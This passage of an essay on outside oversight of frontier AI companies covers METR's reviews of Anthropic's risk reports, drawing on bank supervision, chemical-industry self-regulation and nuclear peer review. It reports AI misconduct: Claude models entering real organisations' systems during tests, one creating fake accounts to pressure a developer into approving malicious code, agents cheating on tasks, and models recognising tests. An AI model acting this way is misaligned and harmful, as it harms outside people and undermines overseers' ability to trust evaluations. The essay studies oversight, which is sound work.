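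METR advised Anthropic to avoid exposing its models' reasoning to grading pressure in future, and Anthropic suggested steps in that direction. The following August, Anthropic's new risk report disclosed the same kind of problem. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the models' reasoning was exposed to this pressure "quite a lot".

The second review, of a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, also led to quick revisions. METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic had revised the report by 3 March. METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, which are listed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Most concerned the report's argument. For example, METR had wanted Anthropic to state more clearly what capabilities a model would need to sabotage anything, which Anthropic could do without changing how it trained or monitored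 its models.

The revision did not resolve two larger objections. METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise that many of Anthropic's test scenarios were artificial, so good behaviour in them proved little. METR also found very limited evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

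In May, METR criticized the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Five of the 16 employees had first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up only with those five and then reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, though one of them had never directly answered the question. The most reassuring answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at zero.

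METR had already complained in March that Anthropic's wording overstated the result. This time it expected Anthropic to correct the count. It also recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. METR still accepted that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and Opus 4.6's months in public use, but it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

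Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addressed one of METR's objections more directly. METR had argued that AI could speed up research dangerously before it automated all of it. By then Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research, and it reported that AI was making its own research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But Anthropic was already tracking its pace of progress in February, so it might have made the change anyway. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the report was less definite, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

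Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk, the risk that models act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). METR hadn't asked for this change, and in March it had agreed with the "very low" rating.

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the new rating. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

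The October review was fairly light because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

METR's main reason for reassurance will weaken as models improve. Anthropic's next risk report will be the first chance to see whether the company has acted on the October criticisms. The table compares METR's earlier advice with what happened afterwards.

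| METR's advice | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid training that puts pressure on a model's written reasoning | October 2025 | Anthropic suggested steps, but disclosed the problem again in August 2026 |
| Gather and document incidents more thoroughly | October 2025 | Anthropic missed a January 2026 incident until August, then searched far more widely |
| Develop tests that can set an upper limit on what models can do | October 2025, March 2026 | Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey in February; its best task-based tests had become too easy by August |
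| Investigate how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour | March 2026 | Anthropic listed it as a limitation in August |
| Attack the monitoring systems to find weaknesses | March 2026 | METR did this for three weeks, with Anthropic's agreement |
| Extend monitoring of Claude Code from 10% of use towards 100% | March 2026 | No traceable change |
| Improve the staff survey | May 2026 | METR expected a corrected count; no traceable change to the survey's design |
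| Consider large speed-ups short of full automation | May 2026 | Anthropic revised its threshold and estimated its speed-up in August |

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which its own staff also use. Mowshowitz lists a case from the August report in which unrestricted agents ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. This doesn't show whether Anthropic had extended its monitoring by then, but monitoring was incomplete for at least part of the period.

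The test of the monitoring systems is the best sign that Anthropic followed advice about its practices as well as its writing. But METR published the results only two weeks after the March review, so the two organizations may have agreed on the test before METR formally recommended it.

Anthropic quickly made the changes that took little money or time. It could answer an objection to an argument within a week, but it's harder to find a case where METR's advice led it to spend a lot of money or slow its work down. The incentive condition predicts this when $L$ is small. However, outsiders can see a rewritten paragraph more easily than a new monitoring system, which might take months to build and never appear in a public report.

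METR has also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion every time, though in November METR thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic has therefore never had to decide whether to hold back a model because METR rejected its conclusion.

### Repairs after outside tests

Other developers have also fixed problems after outside tests, including tests by the British and American government institutes. METR gave OpenAI recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, and published those recommendations with details of OpenAI's follow-up.

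Most of these repairs show only that developers act on new information. A patch may take a few days of an engineer's time, and a developer that makes one might still refuse a repair that would delay a launch.

A discovery at Anthropic in August comes a little closer to showing an effect on motive. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic realised that its search had missed some, and found a fourth case among them.

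Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and Anthropic found no further cases as serious as the four already known. Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident, and it did so because it was preparing to let METR look. This is roughly how supporters of oversight expect the prospect of inspection to work. However, Anthropic had already disclosed three incidents and had plenty of other reasons to search thoroughly.

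The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. In March, METR wrote that it would have been less confident about that model if the public hadn't been using it for weeks without major incidents. The January incident occurred in a test, not in public use, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement. But Anthropic missed a break-in by the same model for seven months, so the absence of known incidents is weaker evidence than it seemed in March.

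It can also be hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case it created fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute itself made the most definite repair. It had deliberately enabled internet access for such tests, and no longer does so as standard practice.

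Newer Claude models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the training has improved or the models have become better at recognising tests. An evaluator who reports a fault and then sees better scores therefore can't assume the developer has fixed it.

### Thirty-one open warnings

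Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had much more power than METR, and they found many of the bank's faults. When the bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, led a review that the Fed published that April. He blamed the bank's managers and board but also concluded that supervisors hadn't done enough to make the bank fix the problems they had identified.

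The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which fell in value when interest rates rose. Its own model showed it was exceeding its limits for this risk. In April 2022 its managers changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it. Their pay depended on short-term profits and share performance, with no measure of how well they handled risk.

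Examiners warned the bank about its cash planning in late 2021 and about its management in 2022. That August they began preparing an enforcement agreement that would have required the bank to make fixes, but they hadn't finished it when the bank failed seven months later. Staff told Barr's team that they had felt pressure to lighten the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting.

Managers have a reason to delay a repair when a warning has no deadline. Suppose the repair costs 10 units, and each month of delay costs 0.5 units in extra meetings and paperwork. A manager who expects to change jobs in a year would spend 6 units by waiting and 10 by making the repair. Detecting the fault earlier wouldn't help, because the manager already knows about it.

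One failure doesn't show that supervision is useless, partly because nobody reports on the banks that supervisors kept out of trouble. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) looks for those successes. The Federal Reserve divides the United States into districts and gives extra attention to the largest banks in each one. A medium-sized bank can therefore get more of the examiners' time in a district of small banks than in a district of large ones. Banks that got more attention for this reason made safer loans, had more stable results and suffered less in downturns, without growing more slowly or making less profit.

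*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) examines a reduction in supervision. In 1983, the office that supervised savings institutions in Texas and nearby states lost most of its supervisory staff when it moved from Little Rock to Dallas. The institutions it oversaw took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and their failures were more costly.

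Together, these studies are good evidence that close supervision makes banks safer on average. But they compare more and less attention from supervisors who could give orders in either case, so they don't show what would happen if an organization without that authority, such as METR, monitored a bank just as closely. Perhaps banks usually act on warnings because they expect harsher action if they don't, and at Silicon Valley Bank that action was slow to come.

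### Responsible Care

Chemical companies tried self-regulation without penalties. Their American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and other matters. In the early years, the association didn't require outside audits or expel companies for breaking the codes.

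*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared toxic emissions at 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox found no evidence that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, had improved faster than other companies, and some evidence that they had improved more slowly. Companies with dirtier facilities were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that without sanctions, such a programme is vulnerable to companies that want the reputation it gives them without doing the work.

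Later research suggests that the programme reduced accidents but not pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16%. In a companion study, they estimated that membership cut accidents by about two-thirds. An explosion can wreck the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. The difference resembles the one between dangerous machines in California and dirty chimneys in India. A voluntary programme may be enough when a company needs help to do something that is already in its interest.

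In the 2000s, the association began requiring members to get outside certification. This removed one weakness, but certifiers mainly check whether a company has a working system for managing safety and pollution, and a company could have one without cutting its emissions much.

Certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, seems to have reduced pollution. A facility can be certified only after an outside audit. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions faster than the rest, after accounting for differences between the facilities that joined and those that didn't. The penalties were mild, but a facility that failed an audit could lose a certificate that its customers might ask for.

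METR does not issue a certificate when it reviews Anthropic. Anthropic can publish a report that METR considers inadequate and keep selling the same models to the same customers. If AI buyers came to expect a certificate, as Brundage and colleagues hope, an evaluator with no legal power could put more pressure on a developer. Developers would also have more reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

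### What a bad report can cost an AI company

Suppose a company could repair its monitoring by delaying a new model for four weeks, and the model would earn $100 million a week. The repair would then cost $400 million, and the company would make it only if it expected to lose more than that by leaving the fault alone.

Publicity can cause that kind of loss if investors are watching. In 1989 American companies had to publish their releases of toxic chemicals for the first time. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most on the news later reduced their emissions more than their competitors did, although no one had ordered them to. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic has filed papers to sell shares to the public. Once it does, critical reviews could lower its share price, and investors could sue if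 it had misled them about a serious risk.

Investors respond to a review only if it is alarming. Mowshowitz headed his discussion of the October review "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", and a busy investor will probably remember the second half. METR judges the quality of Anthropic's evidence separately from the size of the risk, which is good science but makes its criticism less damaging to the company.

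The company could lose more money if customers left. If losing 1% of its customers would cost it $100 million, a $400 million repair would pay for itself once the company expected to lose 4% of them without it. If there were only a 50% chance that anyone would detect and report the fault, the report would have to drive away 8% of customers to justify the repair.

Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day when they thought their own money was in danger. Supervisors had kept their warnings confidential, so depositors couldn't press the bank to fix its problems earlier, and their sudden withdrawals destroyed it. AI customers will leave if a product leaks their data. They have less reason to leave a developer that monitors its internal agents badly, since most of the harm might fall on other people. They also may not want to wait four weeks for a better model.

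Insurance looks like an even weaker incentive. If the company pays $20 million a year for cover and a bad report doubles the price, the extra $20 million is a twentieth of the cost of the repair. An insurer could also refuse cover, which would matter more if customers or lenders required it. Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, argue that insurers generally do much less to make their clients careful than many scholars have supposed. Insurers also cap what they will pay, so they have little reason to charge for the risk of losses above the cap.

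A company can also promise in advance to act on bad news. Anthropic's safety framework once included some promises of this kind, but the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that the latest version abandons earlier commitments to slow down or stop if the company can't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the changes as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz. That may be reasonable in a field where thresholds can turn out to be badly chosen. But if a company can rewrite a promise when it becomes hard to keep, an evaluator can't rely on that promise to get the company to act on a bad finding.

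A legal order is the only one of these consequences that can reliably outweigh the cost of a $400 million repair, because it can block the launch until the company makes the repair. The $30 million FRONTIER Act penalty in the earlier example would be less than a tenth of that cost.

However, a regulator that can only ban a product or leave it alone may be too cautious to act. The Fed's treatment of another bank suggests a middle option. In 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Fed barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its management and controls. Wells Fargo stayed open, but it lost business to competitors for as long as the order lasted. The bank didn't satisfy the Fed until June 2025, so the pressure didn't produce quick repairs.

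An AI regulator could impose a similar limit by capping the number of agents a company runs internally until it can monitor all of them. Each week the company delayed, it would lose some of the research that agents above the cap could have done. For a company with close rivals, that loss might be a stronger reason to fix the monitoring than anything METR could publish.

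## Do improvements spread across the industry?

A cap on internal agents would hurt a company mostly because its rivals could operate without one. The same is true of many other safety measures. The cost of a measure, $C$ in the incentive condition, therefore includes whatever the company loses to competitors by adopting it, and that loss depends on how careful the competitors are.

### What it costs to be careful alone

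Suppose two companies are competing for a market worth 100 units. Careful testing costs 10. A company that skips testing launches sooner but expects to lose 15 through accidents. If both companies make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one skips testing, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each pair of numbers in the table shows company A's earnings, then company B's.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
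|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 40, 40 | 10, 65 |
| **A rushes** | 65, 10 | 35, 35 |

A earns 25 more by rushing, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both rush and each earns 35, although each would have earned 40 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the harm that accidents do to everyone else. That harm makes rushing worse for society but doesn't change what either company prefers.

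Care therefore costs A 25 rather than the 10 it seems to cost, because A also loses 30 in sales and saves 15 by avoiding accidents. If rushing brought an expected loss of 20 from exposure, that would exceed the 10 but not the 25, so both companies would keep rushing. Each would earn 15, and oversight would have reduced their earnings without making anyone safer.

Now suppose the expected loss from exposure is 30. If only A admits evaluators, A becomes careful and earns 10, while B rushes and earns 65. A would have earned 35 if neither company had admitted evaluators, so it loses by volunteering alone. If both admit evaluators, both are careful and each earns 40. A company can therefore have a selfish reason to want strict oversight, as long as its rivals are subject to it too. This fits Amodei's plan, in which Anthropic admits evaluators on its own and asks governments to make other companies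 match it.

The race to the top would work by changing companies' market shares. If customers and recruits valued care enough to keep the share of a company that rushed alone below 55, companies would do better by being careful, even without a penalty. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how many customers a company loses by launching late.

### Paying regulators to stay alert

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds regulators to a race of this kind. In its model, a government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and every AI company must hire one. Each regulator decides whether to pay for good detection methods, and companies see this decision before they choose how careful to be. Some companies are always careful, some never are, and some are careful only when their regulator has good detection methods.

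In Bova and colleagues' model, rushing makes a company faster but risks a disaster that would wipe out its gains. If rushing makes the company 1.5 times as fast and the prize is large, society does better with careful companies once the risk of disaster exceeds about 33%. But without regulation, companies tend to keep rushing until the risk reaches about 78%. Bova and colleagues call the range in between the *dilemma zone*. In their main example, a good regulator catches 60% of rushing companies and slows those it catches to half the speed of a careful company, while a poor regulator catches none.

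The government can't tell good regulators from poor ones in advance, so it has to rely on how it pays them. It could pay a flat fee for each company they cover, or a bounty for each rushing company they catch. Bova and colleagues recommend a third option, *vigilant incentives*, in which the government pays every regulator but takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour.

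The table uses their example, in which good methods cost a regulator 1 unit and the payment is 1.2 units. It assumes that companies are careful only when they face a good regulator.

| Payment rule | Good regulator earns | Poor regulator earns | Better choice for the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 0.2 | 1.2 | Poor methods |
| Bounty | −1 | 0 | Poor methods |
| Vigilant | 0.2 | 0 | Good methods |

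A flat fee fails because a regulator can save money by using poor methods and still be paid the same. A bounty for catching violators also fails, because a good regulator deters violations and then earns nothing.

For vigilant incentives to work, the payment $g$ has to satisfy

$$g > \frac{r_l - r_h}{1 - p_l^2}$$

where $r_l - r_h$ is the extra profit from using poor methods and $p_l$ is the chance that a poor regulator catches a rushing company anyway. With the figures above, the payment must exceed 1. If a poor regulator caught half of the rushing companies, it would sometimes keep the money, and the payment would have to exceed 1.33.

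For the payment to encourage good regulation, companies must also respond to the quality of their regulator. If companies would be careful regardless, every regulator keeps the payment and poor ones profit more, as they do with a flat fee. If companies would rush regardless, even good regulators often lose the payment, so few invest. Bova and colleagues see some merit in this second outcome, because it stops regulators from spending money where they can't deter anyone. Even in the dilemma zone, not every regulator in their simulations becomes good. Companies sometimes become careful out of habit, regulators stop investing because nothing seems wrong, and companies start rushing again.

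The approach also needs someone to find out what the regulators missed, so Bova and colleagues want the government to monitor AI companies itself. The approach can also make companies too cautious. When rushing gives a large speed advantage and the risk is fairly low, the model implies that society would prefer companies to rush. That conclusion is weaker if accidents harm many people outside the industry.

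METR, one of today's embedded evaluators, takes no payment from the companies, and a donor who supports it regardless of its findings is in effect paying a flat fee. Its reputation could act as a bounty if people trusted it more each time it exposed a scandal, and Bova and colleagues warn against reputation systems that work this way. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to vigilant incentives, because a verifier could lose its licence for passing a poorly protected model.

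The simulations used 50 regulators and 50 companies, all of which learned by copying their most successful peers. Frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen companies, with managers who plan ahead, and only a few evaluators. More importantly, companies in the model can't refuse to hire a regulator. The model therefore shows how to pay regulators once a law requires companies to hire them, but not that a company would hire one because a rival had.

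### What rivals did after Anthropic's pledge

The autumn of 2026 offers a rough test of whether improvements spread across the industry. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that they would stay permanently and have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams. They would also be free to publish without Anthropic's editorial control.

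Leaders of rival companies quickly endorsed the idea. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter links to posts by Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as calls for embedding evaluators. Based on the times encoded in the X post IDs, Musk posted about an hour after Amodei, Altman two and a half hours after, Hassabis nine hours after and Nadella about thirty. That left them little time to work out what employee-like access would involve.

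The next step was weaker but covered more companies. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
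- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The fourth layer is useful because it gives someone a duty to respond to bad news. But the accord doesn't require employee-like access and sets no penalties or timetable. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

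*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, drafted the accord and circulated it before the lunch where the executives signed it. Zuckerberg was not among the leaders whose posts the AI Evaluator Forum cited. Nadella was, and he attended the lunch, but Microsoft didn't sign. Amazon didn't sign either, though Jeff Bezos attended. Zuckerberg described the text as something "the whole industry could come to", which probably explains why it requires less than Amodei had promised, since a voluntary agreement can't require much more than its least willing signatory will accept.

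The administration then set up a task force, which had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on some dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December. The companies are also to announce by then how they will introduce their controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

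These dates are better than none, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything.

| Signatory | Did its leader back embedded evaluators in September? | Embedded evaluators announced by early December |
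|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, first | METR, with employee-like access; Accenture; SecureBio also works as an evaluator |
| OpenAI | Yes | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, with narrower access |
| Google | Yes, through Hassabis | None |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Yes | None |
| Meta | Not among the posts the Forum cited | None |
| Nvidia | Not among the posts the Forum cited | None |

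OpenAI's pilots are the best evidence that the pledge spread. Altman made his promise in response to Amodei's, and Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. The assessors are credible and have seen material outsiders rarely see. But the accord gave OpenAI a promise that is easier to keep than Altman's, and a company that can meet a weak common standard has less reason to match the leader's higher one.

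One safety practice has moved between companies in a more concrete way. By November, METR had tested OpenAI's monitoring in an exercise like the one at Anthropic in March, and had provisionally agreed with OpenAI to run another. An evaluator that works at several companies can take a useful test from one to the next without revealing what it found at the first. This doesn't depend on companies competing for recruits or customers, although the second company still has to let the evaluator in.

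Some of Google's and Meta's contact with evaluators came before the pledge. In February and March, both joined Anthropic and OpenAI in METR's study of internal AI agents and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Companies may find it easier to give outsiders brief access alongside every major rival than to give them ongoing access.

The effect of oversight that autumn is also hard to isolate because the companies faced other pressures. By September the public knew about the attack on Hugging Face and several other break-ins by AI agents, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17–20 September in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. Congressional elections were five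 weeks away when the companies signed.

OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, seven weeks before it signed agreements with its assessors. Something other than embedded evaluators must have prompted that decision, and the same pressures could have led to the pilots. The pledge probably affected the form and timing of OpenAI's response. It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have invited any assessors without the pledge.

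Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law later. Bova and colleagues expect voluntary agreements to be more credible when regulators can catch companies that break them, but they also assume that somebody will punish the offender, and the accord names no one to do that.

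### Rivals outside the accord

No Chinese developer signed. In the two-company example, a company that is careful alone loses 30 units of sales to its rival, whether that rival is in San Francisco or Hangzhou. If all the American companies became careful while Chinese ones rushed, they would stop losing customers to one another but might still lose them to Chinese rivals.

Amodei leaves coordination with authoritarian states to the third step of his plan, and accepts that checking their compliance will be difficult. Trump is less interested in coordination. The United States and China agreed in September on a channel for handling AI incidents, but Rugaber and colleagues quote Trump's reason for not going further: "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" Such a channel might spread news of accidents, but it wouldn't place evaluators inside AI companies.

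Downloadable models, which American as well as Chinese companies make, are a separate problem. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model on a private computer. The developer can't monitor those copies, and an order to withdraw the model wouldn't delete them. To prevent harm, an evaluator therefore has to object before the release. METR, for example, gave OpenAI recommendations on its downloadable gpt-oss models before their release.

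Outsiders can test models that are free to download without permission from the developer, but they can't see how the developer trained them or what its staff knew. These models also add to the pressure on careful companies, because customers who don't want to wait for a delayed product may be able to download a free alternative.

### What public scorecards show

If safer practices spread, repeated measurements of several companies should show the laggards catching up. A Stanford-led research team publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power, risks and the effects of use. The same six companies appeared in each of the October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025 editions.

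| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | +41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | +27 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −23 |

Publicity seemed to work in the first seven months, when the average score across all companies rose from 37 to 58. This was partly because the researchers asked developers to submit reports, and many disclosed things they had never published. By the end of 2025 the average had fallen to about 41, but the drop exaggerates how much disclosure got worse, because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used different and generally more demanding criteria and a different set of companies.

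Changes in the companies' ranking are harder to explain that way. Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores of the six in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. The weakest companies improved, as the race to the top would predict, but the strongest didn't keep their lead. Meta apparently didn't value a good score enough to keep disclosing as much. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 edition, so an established company can be far more open than most frontier developers, though IBM isn't competing with them to build the most capable model.

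The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives a more favourable picture. The institute, a non-profit that has campaigned to slow AI development, has a panel of experts grade companies in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
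| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu, later Z.ai | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D− |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved closer to Anthropic over that year, as Amodei would expect. The others remained well behind. No company received more than a D for its plans to control AI that might surpass human abilities, so the leader wasn't setting a high standard for others to follow there. The institute also changed its criteria between editions, and a company can gain marks by publishing a document it had already written or by answering the institute's questions more fully.

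OpenAI's score fell on the first scorecard and rose on the second over roughly the same period. Both results could be right, since a company can hire more safety staff while publishing less about its training data. An improvement on one scorecard therefore doesn't show that a company has become more careful in general, and companies can advertise whichever score makes them look better.

Neither scorecard covers much of what models do when they are working. This month the security company Gray Swan began measuring some of this behavior with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tracks how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Grok 4.7, from Musk's company, in 50.9%.

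Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst, at 62.8%. The gap between the two Google models is far larger than the gap between the best models from the three leading companies. A single grade for Google would have hidden this, and customers who saw only the flagship model's result would not know how Flash did.

There is no trend yet, so the tracker can't show whether embedded evaluators or anything else has made models better behaved, but it does supply a baseline. Suppose that next year Anthropic's rate has halved from 4% to 2%. That would be little evidence that evaluators helped if the rate at a company without them had also halved, from 8% to 4%. The evidence would be stronger if only companies with evaluators had improved, though those companies might already have been improving faster.

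### One press release and its neighbours

The American workplace safety agency provides better evidence that publicity can make other employers more careful. In 2009 it began issuing press releases about employers with serious violations, usually when the proposed fine was at least $40,000. Employers fined slightly more than that got a press release, while those fined slightly less usually didn't. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (*American Economic Review*, 2020) compares what happened around the two groups.

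After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Injuries fell too, so the improvement wasn't only in paperwork. Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

That effect is far larger than those of the inspections in California. The evidence suggested that employers wanted to avoid being named in the news next, because their workers might then leave or demand changes. This resembles Amodei's account of recruits who push companies to copy a practice, except that these employers were avoiding a punishment rather than seeking a reward. The same mechanism could work in AI, where companies compete for a small pool of engineers, many of whom live near one another and know people at rival firms.

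The disclosures of summer 2026 fit this pattern. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reported break-ins by its own models, and by 6 August Meta had also reported an incident, according to headlines that Mascellino cites. OpenAI's embarrassment probably led the others to look, or at least made it easier for them to admit what they had found. Amodei later wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. But these companies were reporting harm that had already occurred, while Johnson measured whether neighbours prevented violations, which is more useful to know.

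The press releases also had legal enforcement behind them. An inspector had visited, compared the workplace with written rules and proposed a fine, so a neighbouring employer knew what counted as a violation and could expect similar treatment. When METR publishes a criticism of Anthropic's risk report, Google has no rule for judging which of its own practices would deserve the same criticism. A short public notice naming a company, a specific lapse and the commitment it broke would be closer to the press releases Johnson studied than a long technical review would. The accord's minimum standards could serve as those commitments if the companies published them.

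### How nuclear plants came to review one another

Nuclear power is the best-known example of an industry that learned to regulate itself. Nine months after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees explains how INPO worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

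Every company with a nuclear plant joined INPO. Roughly every two years, INPO sent each plant a team that included experienced staff from other companies. The team stayed for about two weeks, watched people work, compared what they saw with the best practice elsewhere and graded the plant. INPO kept the grades from the public, but once a year its president showed them, with company names, to the assembled chief executives. Few of them wanted their company at the bottom. The industry's mutual insurer also came to charge better-rated plants less.

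A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by 1990. Rees credits INPO with much of the industry's improvement, but its effect is hard to isolate because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and there is no group of American plants outside INPO to compare. INPO's reviewers also visited Davis-Besse, but their reviews did not stop the hole in its reactor lid from growing.

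The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure on its own. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board that the company still hadn't changed its approach, and the company's chairman and president left soon afterwards. INPO helped to remove them, but only after the regulator had closed the plant and made the consequences of ignoring INPO obvious.

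| What helped INPO | Do AI companies share it? |
|---|---|
| An accident at one company threatens all of them | Partly; a scandal may bring rules for everyone, but can also send customers to a rival |
| Few companies, with similar technology | Yes, at the frontier |
| Every operator is a member | No; Microsoft, Amazon and all Chinese developers are outside the accord |
| Members don't compete for customers | No |
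| Reviewers agree on what good practice looks like | Not yet; the signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards |
| A regulator can shut down a bad performer | Only partly; the EU can restrict a model, while American powers are unsettled |
| Insurance costs depend on the grade | Not to any important extent |

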